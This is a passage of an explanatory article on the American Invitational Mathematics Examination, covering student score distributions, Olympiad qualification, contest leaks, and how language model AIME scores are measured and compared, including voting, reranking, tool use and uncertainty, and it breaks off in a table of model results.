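# Language model scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2023 to 2025

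## The exam and how students score on it

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-problem contest for high school students in the United States. Every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has run the exam every year since 1983. Students qualify for it by scoring well on the multiple-choice American Mathematics Competitions (the AMC 10 and AMC 12), and the best AIME scorers go on to the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they write proofs.

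The AIME has also become a standard test for artificial intelligence because its problems are hard, a computer can mark the answers, and the MAA writes new problems every year. The best language models solved about one AIME problem in ten in 2023 and more than nine in ten by the end of 2025.

A language model is a computer program, in practice a very large neural network, that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by repeating that prediction. A chain of thought is working that the model writes out before it commits to an answer, which breaks a long calculation into short steps that build on the earlier ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In that training, the model attempts many problems, and the procedure reinforces the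 kinds of working that ended in correct answers. The extra training matters a lot for contest mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that runs models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place. The project leaves models without this training off its leaderboard because they consistently do worse.

### Who sits the exam, and under what rules

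Students can qualify for the AIME through the AMC 10, which is for tenth grade and below, or the AMC 12, which is open to all high school students. Both are held each autumn and have 25 questions. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so a perfect score is 150. Under the MAA's rules, at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 scorers and the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers are invited to the AIME. Since 2023 the MAA has invited roughly the top 6 to 8% on the AMC 10 and the top 13 to 15% on the AMC 12. The score a student needs depends on how hard the paper was. According to *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards*, a page from Areteem, a company that teaches contest mathematics, 99 points were enough on the AMC 10B of autumn 2025. Students can also qualify through the USA Mathematical Talent Search, a free contest in written proofs, where 68 points out of 75 have earned an invitation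 since 2025.

From 2000 to 2026 the MAA gave two exams a year, except in 2020, when the pandemic forced it to replace the second with an online exam. AIME I is held on the main date, and AIME II, which has different problems, is for students who cannot make that date. The MAA disqualifies anyone who takes both, so a student's score covers 15 problems, while a model tested on the whole year's exams is scored on 30.

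Through 2026, students took the exam at the school where they had taken the AMC. The teacher, administrator or other responsible adult who supervised them was not supposed to be related to any of them. The rules forbid calculators and now also forbid rulers and protractors, although students could once bring a ruler and compass.

Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Wrong answers lose no points, so *AIME Format & Scoring*, a lesson from an online course by The Axiom Academy, advises students to fill in every blank before time runs out. Random guesses rarely help, because each problem has a thousand possible answers. A student who guessed on all 15 would average 0.015 points, while random guessing on the AMC, which has five choices per question, would average about 30 points out of 150.

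### What a point costs

The problems get harder, roughly, from the first to the fifteenth. Problem 1 of the 2003 AIME I is a typical opener. It gives the equation

((3!)!)! ÷ 3! = k × n!

where k and n are positive integers and n is as large as possible, and asks for k + n. The exclamation mark stands for the factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to the given one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Working from the inside out, (3!)! is 6!, or 720, and the top of the fraction is 720!. That number has well over a thousand digits, and the point of the problem is that no one needs it. Since 720! = 720 × 719!, dividing by 6 leaves 120 × 719!. So k = 120 and n = 719, and the answer is 839. (n cannot be 720, because k would then be one sixth.) A practised student needs a minute or two.

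Problem 14 of the 2012 AIME I is the second-to-last problem on the exam. Three complex numbers a, b and c are the zeros of the polynomial z³ + qz + r, and |a|² + |b|² + |c|² = 250. Plotted in the complex plane, they are the corners of a right triangle with hypotenuse h. The task is to find h².

The polynomial has no z² term, and the coefficient of z² is minus the sum of the zeros, so a + b + c = 0. The triangle's centroid, the average of its three corners, is therefore at the origin, and |a|, |b| and |c| are the distances from the centroid to the corners. In any triangle, the squares of those three distances add up to one third of the sum of the squared sides. Here they add up to 250, so the squared sides add up to 3 × 250 = 750. In a right triangle, the squares of the two legs add up to h², so the squares of all three sides add up to 2h². Therefore 2h² = 750 and h² = 375.

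This solution takes four lines and almost no arithmetic. The problem is hard enough to be number 14 because a student has to connect a fact about polynomials with a fact about triangles, and one who misses the connection can fill pages with coordinates without solving it. Both problems are worth one point. A student who finds the centroid but miscalculates 750 ÷ 2 gets zero, the same as one who leaves the answer blank. A student who assumes without justification that the two legs are equal will also arrive at 375 and get the point.

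### How the scores spread

The mean and median scores below are from the last four years and cover only students who qualified for the exam and took it.

| Paper | Mean score | Median score | Median as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 AIME I | 4.28 | 4 | 26.7% |
| 2023 AIME II | 4.40 | 4 | 26.7% |
| 2024 AIME I | 5.89 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 2024 AIME II | 5.45 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 2025 AIME I | 6.16 | 6 | 40.0% |
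| 2025 AIME II | 6.24 | 6 | 40.0% |
| 2026 AIME I | 6.26 | 6 | 40.0% |
| 2026 AIME II | 6.55 | 6 | 40.0% |

Multiplying a model's percentage by 0.15 gives the equivalent student score. A model that solves 40% of the 2025 problems has the equivalent of 6 points, the median among qualifiers that year. On the 2023 exams, 40% would have placed it well into the upper half of students.

Averages hide the shape of the distribution, and for that a full count is better. In the MAA's *2010 AIME I* every score from 0 to 15 appears with the number of students who got it, for both papers of that year. Grouped into bands, the counts come out like this:

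| Score | AIME I: students | AIME I: share | AIME II: students | AIME II: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 40 | 1.1% | 59 | 2.0% |
| 10 to 12 | 230 | 6.4% | 321 | 11.1% |
| 7 to 9 | 472 | 13.0% | 836 | 28.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,053 | 29.1% | 1,000 | 34.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 1,507 | 41.7% | 610 | 21.0% |
| 0 | 316 | 8.7% | 78 | 2.7% |
| All | 3,618 | 100% | 2,904 | 100% |

Just over half of the 3,618 students who took the AIME I scored 3 or less. Almost 9% scored 0, even though they had outscored nearly everyone on the AMC. Only 270 students scored 10 or more. Of these, 26 scored 13, 11 scored 14, and three solved all 15 problems.

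Students scored higher on AIME II that spring, with a mean of 5.91 against 4.12 on AIME I. The median, counted from the same table, was 6 against 3. Different students took the two exams, so some of the gap must come from the problems and some from the students, and the counts are not enough to separate the two causes. The cutoff for the top 1% was 13 on both exams, which was the score of the 36th-ranked student on AIME I and the 29th-ranked student on AIME II.

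The 2023 percentiles look much like those of the 2010 AIME I. Pengi's *Math Competition Performance 2022 2023 Roundup*, a tutoring company's blog post, puts the top 1% at 13 points, the top 2.5% at 11, the top quarter at 6 and the median at 4. A tutoring blog is a weaker source than the MAA, but its mean and median match those of the 2023 AIME I exactly, and its cutoffs for the top 1% and the top quarter are the same as those of the 2010 AIME I, which had nearly the same mean.

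### The top-1% line for 2025

For 2025, Balunovic and colleagues give a figure of 84.4% in a table of model results, in a row for the top 1% of human participants. The same row gives 66.8% for HMMT, a harder student tournament. The main text doesn't explain how the 84.4% was derived, so what it measures has to be inferred from its size.

The 84.4% figure equals 12.66 points out of 15, which no student can score. The nearest possible scores are 12 (80.0%) and 13 (86.7%), so the figure is some kind of average or interpolation, perhaps across the two papers. The wording also allows it to be the average score within the top 1% instead of the score at which the top 1% begins. On the 2010 AIME I, the top 1% began at 13 and averaged about 13.5, or 90%. The 2025 papers had much higher mean scores, so I would expect an average within the top 1% of about 13.5, and 12.66 would be surprisingly low.

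A top 1% cutoff of 12 or 13 fits the other years much better, so the 84.4% is best read as that cutoff.

In 2025 a student had to score 13 to be in the top 1%. The MAA invited about 600 students to its Olympiads in 2026, and its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) describes them as approximately the top 11% of participants. That implies a field of around 5,500, so the top 1% would be about 55 people.

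Balunovic and colleagues also use the distribution of human scores to compare exams from different years. For example, they treat a 2024 score and a 2025 score as equally good if each put a student in the top tenth that year. This corrects for differences in difficulty, assuming the students in both years were about equally strong and equally honest.

### The Olympiad index

The MAA uses the AIME to choose who sits the USAMO and its sister contest for younger students, the USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad (USAJMO). Before 2027 it never did this on the AIME score alone. In 2024 and 2025 it used an index, and the MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) gives the formula:

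USAMO index = AMC 12 score + 10 × AIME score

The USAJMO index is the same with the AMC 10 in place of the AMC 12. Because there are two versions of the AMC 12 (A and B) and two AIME papers, the USAMO has four cutoffs a year. Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs* lists these for 2025:

| | With AIME I | With AIME II |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 12A | 237 | 242 |
| AMC 12B | 249.5 | 251.5 |

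A student who gets 20 questions right and 5 wrong on the AMC 12A scores 120 points. If the student then scores 12 on AIME I, the index is 120 + 10 × 12 = 240, which is above the cutoff of 237, so the student qualifies for the Olympiad. With a 12 on AIME II, the index is still 240, but the cutoff is 242, so the student doesn't qualify. A student with 120 on the AMC 12B would need 13 on AIME I or 14 on AIME II. A student with a perfect 150 on the AMC would need a minimum of 9 to 11 on the AIME, depending on the papers.

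So no single AIME score qualified a student for the Olympiad, and a language model that has taken only the AIME has no index. Any claim that such a model passed the Olympiad cutoff depends on an assumed AMC score. OpenAI made such a claim in 2024, when it ranked its o1 model among the top 500 students in the country.

The cutoffs are also a rough measure of how hard a paper was for strong students. In 2024, students from the AMC 12A needed an index of 245 with AIME I but only 220 with AIME II, a gap equivalent to two and a half AIME points, although the two papers' means differed by less than half a point. Either the later problems on AIME II were unusually hard, or more of the strongest students sat AIME I. Comparing only means or medians would not show this difference.

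### A select group and a moving middle

If the top 14% of AMC 12 entrants receive invitations, the median qualifier has outscored about 93% of entrants. The entrants are themselves mostly students who like mathematics or whose teachers encouraged them. Qualifying used to be more selective. The MAA's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000* reports that 106,994 students took the AMC 10 that year, with an average score of 64.2, and that 1,201 of them (about 1.1%) qualified for the AIME.

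Many qualifiers also train hard for the exam. Rohan Agarwal, a sophomore who has taken the AIME and teaches contest mathematics to younger students, told the student newspaper El Estoque that he studied up to 15 to 20 hours a week at the height of the season (*Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads*, 2026). A model that matches the median qualifier performs as well as someone who is very good at this kind of problem but still cannot solve most of the exam's problems.

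The mean score also rose between 2023 and 2026, by 2.0 points on AIME I and 2.2 on AIME II, but 2023 was a low starting point. Averaged over each year's two papers, the mean was between 4.6 and 6.2 from 2014 to 2022, fell to 4.3 in 2023, and then rose to 5.7, 6.2 and 6.4. The 2023 figure is the lowest from 2014 to 2026. The 2026 figure is the highest, but only slightly above the 6.2 of 2019, and the 2015 AIME II had a higher mean than any paper since. The means of the two 2010 papers differed by 1.8 points, nearly as much as the whole rise since 2023, so easier problems could account for all of that rise.

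They may not be the only cause, because over the same years the contests had a serious problem with leaks.

### Leaks, missing cutoffs and the 2027 exam

Most of the reporting on cheating concerns the AMC. Javeri (2026), in *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning*, reported that sellers openly offered copies of the autumn 2025 AMC 12 before the exam on the Chinese platforms RedNote and WeChat, and on Discord and Reddit. *Solutions for Sale*, in the Lakeside School's student newspaper, Tatler, counted at least 60 high school and college students who regularly sell AMC problems and solutions. Tatler's *Losing Meaning* reported that more than 250 students had perfect scores on one recent AMC 12A, while Javeri wrote that only a handful did in the past.

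The evidence on the AIME itself is much weaker. The petition *Immediate actions to uphold the integrity of AMC/AIME/USAMO Competitions* alleges systematic leaking and asks the MAA to send out the AIME and USAMO papers only a few hours before the exam instead of days ahead. A petition can be posted without anyone checking its claims.

The MAA has said little in public. After one AMC leak, it announced that it had found the source, disqualified the test site and banned it from future contests, according to The Saratoga Falcon, another student newspaper. The MAA did not cancel or change the test. It also said it would look for unreasonable jumps in students' scores, according to The Survey's *AMC Exam Leak Rattles Tech Community*. Areteem's *Open Letter to the AMC Office at the MAA* had asked for more, including a new exam or adjusted cutoffs for the AIME and the Olympiads, and an explanation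 of whatever the MAA decided. The MAA declined to comment when El Estoque asked in 2026.

It has changed the rules a good deal, however.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME papers | AIME I and AIME II | AIME I and AIME II | One exam, in a two-day window |
| Place | Usually the student's own school | Usually the student's own school | Pearson testing centres |
| Format | 15 problems in three hours | 15 problems in three hours | 8 problems in 90 minutes, then 7 in 90 minutes |
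| Olympiad selection | AMC score + 10 × AIME score | AMC score + 20 × AIME score | AMC score no longer counts after the AIME invitation |
| Olympiad cutoffs | Public | Not public | Not yet set |

In 2026 the MAA moved the Olympiads to official sites, where all students took them at the same time. It first announced 29 sites, and NYU Courant (2026), one of the hosts, later reported 31. The MAA calls common dates essential to the exams' fairness and integrity. It also doubled the AIME's weight in the index, which makes a leaked AMC paper less useful to buyers. But it published no cutoffs that year. The MAA gave only the approximate top 11% in its notice about the 2026 invitations and did not explain why it left out the thresholds. Students who missed an invitation could not tell by how much, and outsiders lost the only public measure of how the strongest students had done on each paper.

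The MAA changed the AIME itself in August 2026, and this time it said the reason was to protect the integrity of the competition. Besides the testing centres and the split format, the 2027 exam has an $85 registration fee, with financial aid for those who need it, and a minimum age of 13.

It is unclear how much leaks have changed AIME scores, or in which direction. Students who qualify by buying the AMC paper will probably score badly on the AIME, which lowers the mean if there are many of them. They also raise the AMC cutoff, which keeps out honest students near the margin. Students who obtain the AIME paper itself raise the AIME mean. The 2026 field, which qualified through the AMC papers that Javeri describes, had slightly higher means than the 2025 field. This could mean that there were few cheats, that there were many but an easier paper offset their low scores, or that the AIME also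 leaked to some extent.

The top scores on the 2025 AIME are one piece of evidence against a large-scale leak. If many students had had the answers beforehand, scores of 14 and 15 should have become common, as perfect scores did on the AMC 12A, and the top 1% should have begun at 14 or 15. It began at about 12.7, no higher than in 2010 or 2023. This is not conclusive, since a careful cheater can get a few problems wrong on purpose, and it is not evidence about the 2026 exam.

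Any leaks would have had a limited effect on comparisons with models. If they raised the 2025 median qualifier's score by a whole point, the median without leaks would be 5 instead of 6, and the score a model needs to match it would fall from 40% to 33%. A model would then have first passed the median student earlier, though probably not by much, because model scores were rising so fast. From 2027, human scores will be harder to compare with earlier ones, partly because the age limit will remove a few contestants (59 of those who sat the 2010 AIME I were in seventh grade or below, and some of them must have been under 13). There will also be only one paper a year, so a model test that uses the new problems will have 15 of them instead of 30.

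## What a reported percentage measures

A figure such as "90% on AIME 2025" is an average over many answers. The tester decides how many tries the model gets at each problem, how to settle on one answer when the tries disagree, and whether the model may run code. These decisions can change a model's score by 15 points or more, so two percentages are comparable only if the testers made the same choices. The MathArena project of Balunovic and colleagues is a good reference case because it has simple rules and publishes them in full.

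### From the prompt to the percentage

The MathArena team copies the 30 problems of the year's two papers into a standard template and checks them by hand for typing errors. The model then receives one problem at a time, as text, below a short instruction to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The team also tells the model that the answer is an integer between 0 and 999. The "box" is a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. It lets a program find the final answer among the many other numbers in the response, since a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

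A program called a parser reads the contents of the box, converts them to a mathematical expression and compares it with the official answer. This is easy for the AIME because the parser mostly just has to treat 042 and 42 as the same number. Other contests have answers with fractions and square roots, which can be written in many ways. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, separately checks whether the answer matches. When the two disagree, a person reads the response and corrects the parser if necessary.

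The team also looks for suspiciously short responses. Some companies that host models cut off long responses, which removes the answer at the end. If this happens often, the team may run the model again through another host. There are so few problems that a fault that spoils just one of them in every run lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Each model answers each problem four times, which makes 120 answers for the AIME. The score is the percentage of these that are correct, so one answer is worth 0.83 percentage points. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 95.0%, or 114 correct answers. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was not trained to reason at length, scored 11.7%, or 14 correct answers. Each model runs with the settings its developer recommends, without further tuning.

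This measure is single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1. A problem that the model solves in three of the four runs adds 0.75 to its total, rather than 1. The extra runs only make the average less dependent on luck.

### What voting does

A tester can also use the extra tries to choose a better answer. In a majority vote, the model attempts the problem many times and its most common answer is the one scored. With 64 tries, this is written cons@64, for "consensus". The vote doesn't use the answer key, so it is a legitimate way to solve a problem, but 64 tries take 64 times as much computing as one.

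If a model solves a problem in 40% of its tries, whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers in the other 60% are distributed. In the invented example below, the wrong answers to problem A are spread over 20 numbers, while most wrong tries at problem B give the same number.

| | Problem A: share of tries | Problem A: expected votes out of 64 | Problem B: share of tries | Problem B: expected votes out of 64 |
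|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | 25.6 | 40% | 25.6 |
| Most common wrong answer | 3% | 1.9 | 50% | 32.0 |
| All other wrong answers | 57% | 36.5 | 10% | 6.4 |

On problem A, the right answer will usually get between 18 and 33 votes, and no wrong answer is likely to get more than 6 or 7. The vote fails less than once in 10,000 times, even though the model solves the problem in only 40% of single tries. On problem B, the right answer wins only by luck, about 20% of the time. More tries would lower that chance, and with 1,000 the right answer would almost never win.

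A model's wrong answers to an AIME problem could plausibly vary between attempts or repeat. An arithmetic slip can produce almost any of the thousand possible answers. A misreading tends to produce the same wrong number each time, as when a model counts mirror-image arrangements separately although the problem treats them as one.

### Other ways to count

Reranking also starts from many attempts, but it picks the answer with a scoring function trained to estimate how likely each attempt is to be right. Unlike a vote, it can select a correct answer that the model reaches only rarely. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are right, a vote will probably miss the correct answer, while a good scorer may rank one of those 50 first. A perfect scorer would select a correct answer for every problem that the model got right at least once.

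All-runs-correct scoring counts a problem only if the model solves it in every run. With four runs, a problem that the model solves 40% of the time has a 2.6% (0.4⁴) chance of counting. This measure of reliability is useful to someone who will ask a question once and cannot check the answer.

These measures can differ widely. A hypothetical model might always solve 19 of the 30 problems, never solve 3, and solve each of the other 8 in 40% of its tries. Of those 8, 6 behave like problem A and 2 like problem B.

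| Scoring scheme | Expected problems solved out of 30 | Percentage | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four runs correct | 19.2 | 64.0% | 9.6 |
| Single attempt | 22.2 | 74.0% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote of 64 | 25.4 | 84.7% | 12.7 |
| Perfect reranking of 64 | 27.0 | 90.0% | 13.5 |

The model is the same in every row. Someone who saw only the percentages could easily take them for four generations of models.

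### OpenAI's figures for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three AIME 2024 scores for o1, the company's first reasoning model: 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function reranked 1,000 attempts per problem. The 93% score took 30,000 attempts across the 30 problems. OpenAI did not describe the scoring function further or say how it was trained.

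The same announcement includes a programming contest result that shows how much selection can raise a score. OpenAI entered a model derived from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points. It chose its submissions from candidate programs by using a learned scoring function and running the programs on test cases. OpenAI estimated that random choices from the same candidates would have scored 156.

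Voting helped three OpenAI models by different amounts on AIME 2024:

| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 points |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 points |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 points |

The model with the middle score gained the most from voting, which makes sense if it had the most problems that it could solve sometimes but not always. GPT-4o rarely reached the right answer, so voting could seldom select it.

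On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, voting raised o1's score by only 0.7 points, from 77.3% to 78.0%. The multiple-choice format, which leaves few wrong options for errors to spread across, can't fully explain the small gain, because GPT-4o gained 5.5 points from voting on the same questions. In biology, o1's score was lower with voting, at 68.4% compared with 69.2%. But all three models' voted biology scores are multiples of 1/19, which suggests that there were only 19 biology questions, and the drop would then be a small fraction of one question.

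OpenAI published three AIME 2024 figures for GPT-4o. The main text gives 12%, or 1.8 points out of 15, while the appendix gives 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% for a vote. OpenAI did not explain why the 12% matches neither, though it may come from a separate run. The 9.3% is the right figure to compare with o1's 74%, and xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) lists the same 9.3% for GPT-4o. The choice of figure matters little when comparing GPT-4o with students, since all three are worth about 2 points or less and the median qualifier scored 5 that year.

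The model available to the public in September 2024 was o1-preview, an early version of o1. Its single-attempt score was equivalent to 6.7 points, less than half the 13.9 that OpenAI used to compare o1 with students.

### Was o1 among the top 500 students?

OpenAI wrote that a score of 13.9 placed o1 among the top 500 students in the country and above the cutoff for the USAMO. That score is the 93% result, so both claims depend on reranking 1,000 attempts.

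The USAMO cutoff applied to the index (AMC score plus ten times AIME score), so the second claim also assumes an AMC score. The 2024 cutoffs for the AMC 12A were 245 with AIME I and 220 with AIME II. Subtracting ten times each of o1's AIME scores from these cutoffs gives the AMC scores the model would have needed.

| o1's AIME 2024 score | Points out of 15 | AMC 12A score needed with AIME I | AMC 12A score needed with AIME II |
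|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 11.1 | 134 | 109 |
| Vote of 64 | 12.5 | 120 | 95 |
| Reranking of 1,000 | 13.9 | 106 | 81 |

With the reranked score, o1 would have needed about 18 right answers out of 25 on the AMC 12A to reach the USAMO cutoff if it had taken AIME I. AMC questions are mostly easier than AIME questions, so a model that solves 93% of the AIME could very probably do that. With one attempt per problem, it would have needed at least 22 right answers, which is much less certain. The USAMO claim is therefore likely to be true of the reranked system but uncertain for a single attempt.

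The top-500 claim can be roughly checked against the full score counts from 2010, when 6,522 students took one of the two papers. That year 99 students scored 13 or more and 650 scored 10 or more, so the 500th-ranked student scored between 10 and 12. A score of 13.9 would have been far inside the top 500, and 11.1 would have been near the edge. The 2024 papers and students were different, and the mean on AIME I was 1.8 points higher than in 2010, so a given score probably earned a lower rank. Even so, the top 500 looks like a cautious description of 13.9. The main weakness of the comparison is that the 13.9 score used a thousand attempts at each problem, while a student gets one.

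### The dispute over Grok 3

A similar choice started a public argument five months later, in February 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 3 and a smaller model, Grok 3 mini. xAI had tested both on AIME 2025, whose second paper was only a week old. It gave Grok 3's score as 93.3% and stated in the text that this was a vote of 64 attempts.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* describes what followed. An OpenAI employee pointed out on X that the comparison set xAI's voted scores against a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high effort setting. That score was MathArena's 86.6%. The figures look like this:

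| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in the comparison |

o3-mini scored higher than both Grok models when each model had one attempt, but lower than both when only the Grok models used voting. Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 on a single attempt but lower after voting.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had published charts with voted and unvoted scores side by side, but Data Phoenix did not think the defence held up, because OpenAI had used the two methods for a different purpose. It had shown that o3-mini with one attempt beat the older o1 even when o1 had 64 votes. Giving the older model this advantage made the newer model's win more convincing. xAI gave the advantage to the model it was promoting, so its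 chart could not show which company's model was better.

Others in the discussion argued that a fair comparison must also account for computing budgets. This is a reasonable objection, and it applies to single-attempt scores too. In the tests by Balunovic and colleagues, one run through a contest cost $4.83 on average with GPT-5 and $0.18 with xAI's later Grok 4 Fast. For the price of one GPT-5 run, a user could run Grok 4 Fast about 26 times and take the most common answer to each problem. The two models' single-attempt averages over four contests were less than a point apart.

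The OpenAI employee was right that the chart's comparison was flawed, but the scores were sound. xAI had published its single-attempt scores, and MathArena later measured Grok 3 mini at 81.7% on the same problems, almost exactly what xAI had reported. A later news summary, *Grok 3 Scales Up*, describes the Grok models as using "a large but unspecified amount of computation", although xAI had specified 64 votes in its announcement.

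### Scores with Python

A model can also have access to a Python interpreter, which lets it write a short program, run it and read the result before answering. Many AIME problems become much easier this way. Problem 1 of the 2025 AIME I asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A student can notice that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, whose sum is 70. A program can test every b from 10 to 1,000 and add up the ones that work. This search would not prove that no larger base works, but the AIME doesn't ask for a proof.

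OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. On AIME 2025, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools. With Python, it scored 99.5% with one attempt per problem and 100% with a vote over 8 attempts. Python therefore raised the single-attempt score by almost 7 points and removed more than nine-tenths of the errors.

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article on the GPT-5 launch, reports that the larger o3 scored 88.9% without tools, so Python could add at most 11.1 points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports 94.6% without tools for GPT-5, which limits any gain from Python to 5.4 points. The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam* reports 100% with Python for GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer. The Day After AI is a blog and a weak source. The 5.4-point difference between GPT-5 and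 GPT-5 pro also combines the effects of adding Python and changing the model version.

In both announcements, OpenAI warned against directly comparing scores achieved with tools to scores achieved without them. News coverage did not always include this warning alongside the score. For example, the section heading "100% in AIME 2025 Math" in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* mentions neither Python nor the model version.

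MathArena does not allow tools on the AIME, and its single-attempt results are within about one percentage point of OpenAI's own figures without tools. o3 scored 89.2% in MathArena's tests and 88.9% in OpenAI's, o4-mini scored 91.7% and 92.7%, and GPT-5 scored 95.0% and 94.6%.

### How uncertain a score is

Thirty problems are few, and a different thirty would have given a different score. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by treating each answer as a coin flip that comes up right with probability p. For N independent answers, the 95% confidence interval is

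p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

For a score of 90%, the interval is ±5.4 points if N = 120 and ±10.7 points if N = 30. Balunovic and colleagues describe N as the number of questions, but their published intervals match the number of answers. For example, they report 90.0 ± 5.4 on AIME 2025 for GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, which matches N = 120.

The 120 answers are not independent. A model that fails a hard problem once will usually fail it the other three times, so the extra runs add less information than new problems would. How much this matters depends on what the interval is supposed to cover.

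Suppose a model always solves 26 of the 30 problems, solves 2 of them half the time and never solves the other 2. Its expected score is 90%. If it is run again on the same papers, only the 2 uncertain problems can change the result, and the average of four runs will usually stay within about 2 points of 90%. On two new papers of the same difficulty, the number of problems it can't solve may be 0 or 5 instead of 2, and the score can easily move by 10 points. The published interval of 5 points therefore overstates how much the score would vary on the same papers and understates how much it would vary on new ones.

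Balunovic and colleagues tested how much scores vary between repeated runs on HMMT, the harder student tournament in their comparison. They collected 100 answers per problem from each of four models, split each model's answers into 25 groups of four runs and scored each group. Each model's scores clustered tightly, so four runs are enough to closely estimate its performance on a given set of problems. The experiment couldn't measure how the scores would change with different problems.

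The choice of interval affects comparisons with students. The top-1% cutoff for AIME 2025 is 84.4%. For a model that scores 90%, an interval of ±5.4 points extends down to 84.6%, just above the cutoff, while an interval of ±10.7 points extends down to 79.3%, well below it. Students and models faced the same problems that year, so the narrower interval is the fairer one for claiming that the model beat the cutoff on those papers. Claiming that it would do so on any AIME requires the wider interval.

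Models are also easier to compare when they answer the same problems, because a hard exam lowers every model's score. Balunovic and colleagues use a permutation test, which randomly swaps two models' results on each answer and checks how often the difference in scores is as large as the real one. GPT-5 had the highest score on AIME 2025, but its rank could still be anywhere from 1st to 9th. A gap of two or three points between models near the top is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

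Testing on more problems makes a score more precise. When the team averages four contests with 130 problems in total, GPT-5's interval shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.4. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* similarly combines AIME 2025 with HMMT and two years of the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the same style. The combined score is steadier, but it can't be converted into a human percentile because no student has taken that combination of exams.

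### The closest match to a student's sitting

Single-attempt accuracy without tools most closely matches the conditions a student faces, with one answer per problem and no calculator. A model may try several approaches and check its result within one chain of thought, as a student may on scratch paper. A vote over 64 attempts would correspond to a student sitting the exam 64 times and submitting the most common answer to each problem.

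One argument for counting a voted answer as a single attempt is that voting needs no outside help. If a company built voting into a product, the user would ask once and receive one answer. An outside tester who sees only a closed model's answers can't rule out that it already does something similar. This is a good argument for scoring the system people use, but a poor one for comparing its score with a student's.

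Even the closest scheme differs from a student's exam in several ways. A student has three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, and has to decide when to move on from a problem. MathArena gives a model each problem in a fresh conversation with no shared clock, so a long attempt at problem 9 doesn't reduce the time for problem 10. Models also don't get tired. A model is limited by the length of its response, and the developer can raise that limit by spending more money.

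A student's score comes from one sitting of 15 problems, while a model's 120 answers amount to eight sittings, so luck has mostly averaged out of the model's score. Some students reach 13 points partly because they had a good day or a paper that suited them, and they would average lower over eight exams. A model whose average is exactly at the top-1% line is therefore probably a little stronger, on these problems, than a typical student who scored that many points once.

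## Model scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, placed among the students

Nearly every well-known model released between late 2023 and the end of 2025 has a single-attempt score without tools on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 or both. To place those scores among the students, we need to know how many students got each score. The MAA's full counts for the two 2010 papers appear above. The 2010 AIME II is the better stand-in for 2024 and 2025 because its mean of 5.91 and median of 6 are close to those of the later papers, while the 2010 AIME I had a mean of only 4.12. On the 2010 AIME II, 24% of students scored 3 or less, 13% scored 10 or more and 2% scored 13 or more.

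The top-1% line of 84.4% (12.66 points) applies directly to 2025. For 2024, 13 points is a reasonable guess, since the top 1% began there in both 2010 and 2023.

The table below uses these cutoffs, with points out of 15 in brackets. Scores are single-attempt and without tools unless noted. MathArena ran all the AIME 2025 tests except the last two. Each model with scores on both exams falls in the same cutoff range on both.

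| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | Tester, AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Place among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | Nov 2023 | 3.3% (0.5) | DeepSeek | – | Bottom quarter |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | 6.7% (1.0) | DeepSeek | – | Bottom quarter |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 6.7% (1.0) | DeepSeek | – | Bottom quarter |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | Apr 2024 | 10.0% (1.5) | DeepSeek | – | Bottom quarter |
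| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.3% (1.4) | OpenAI | 11.7% (1.8) | Bottom quarter |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Jun 2024 | 13.3% (2.0) | DeepSeek | – | Bottom quarter |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Sep 2024 | 30.0% (4.5) | Alibaba | – | Just below the median |
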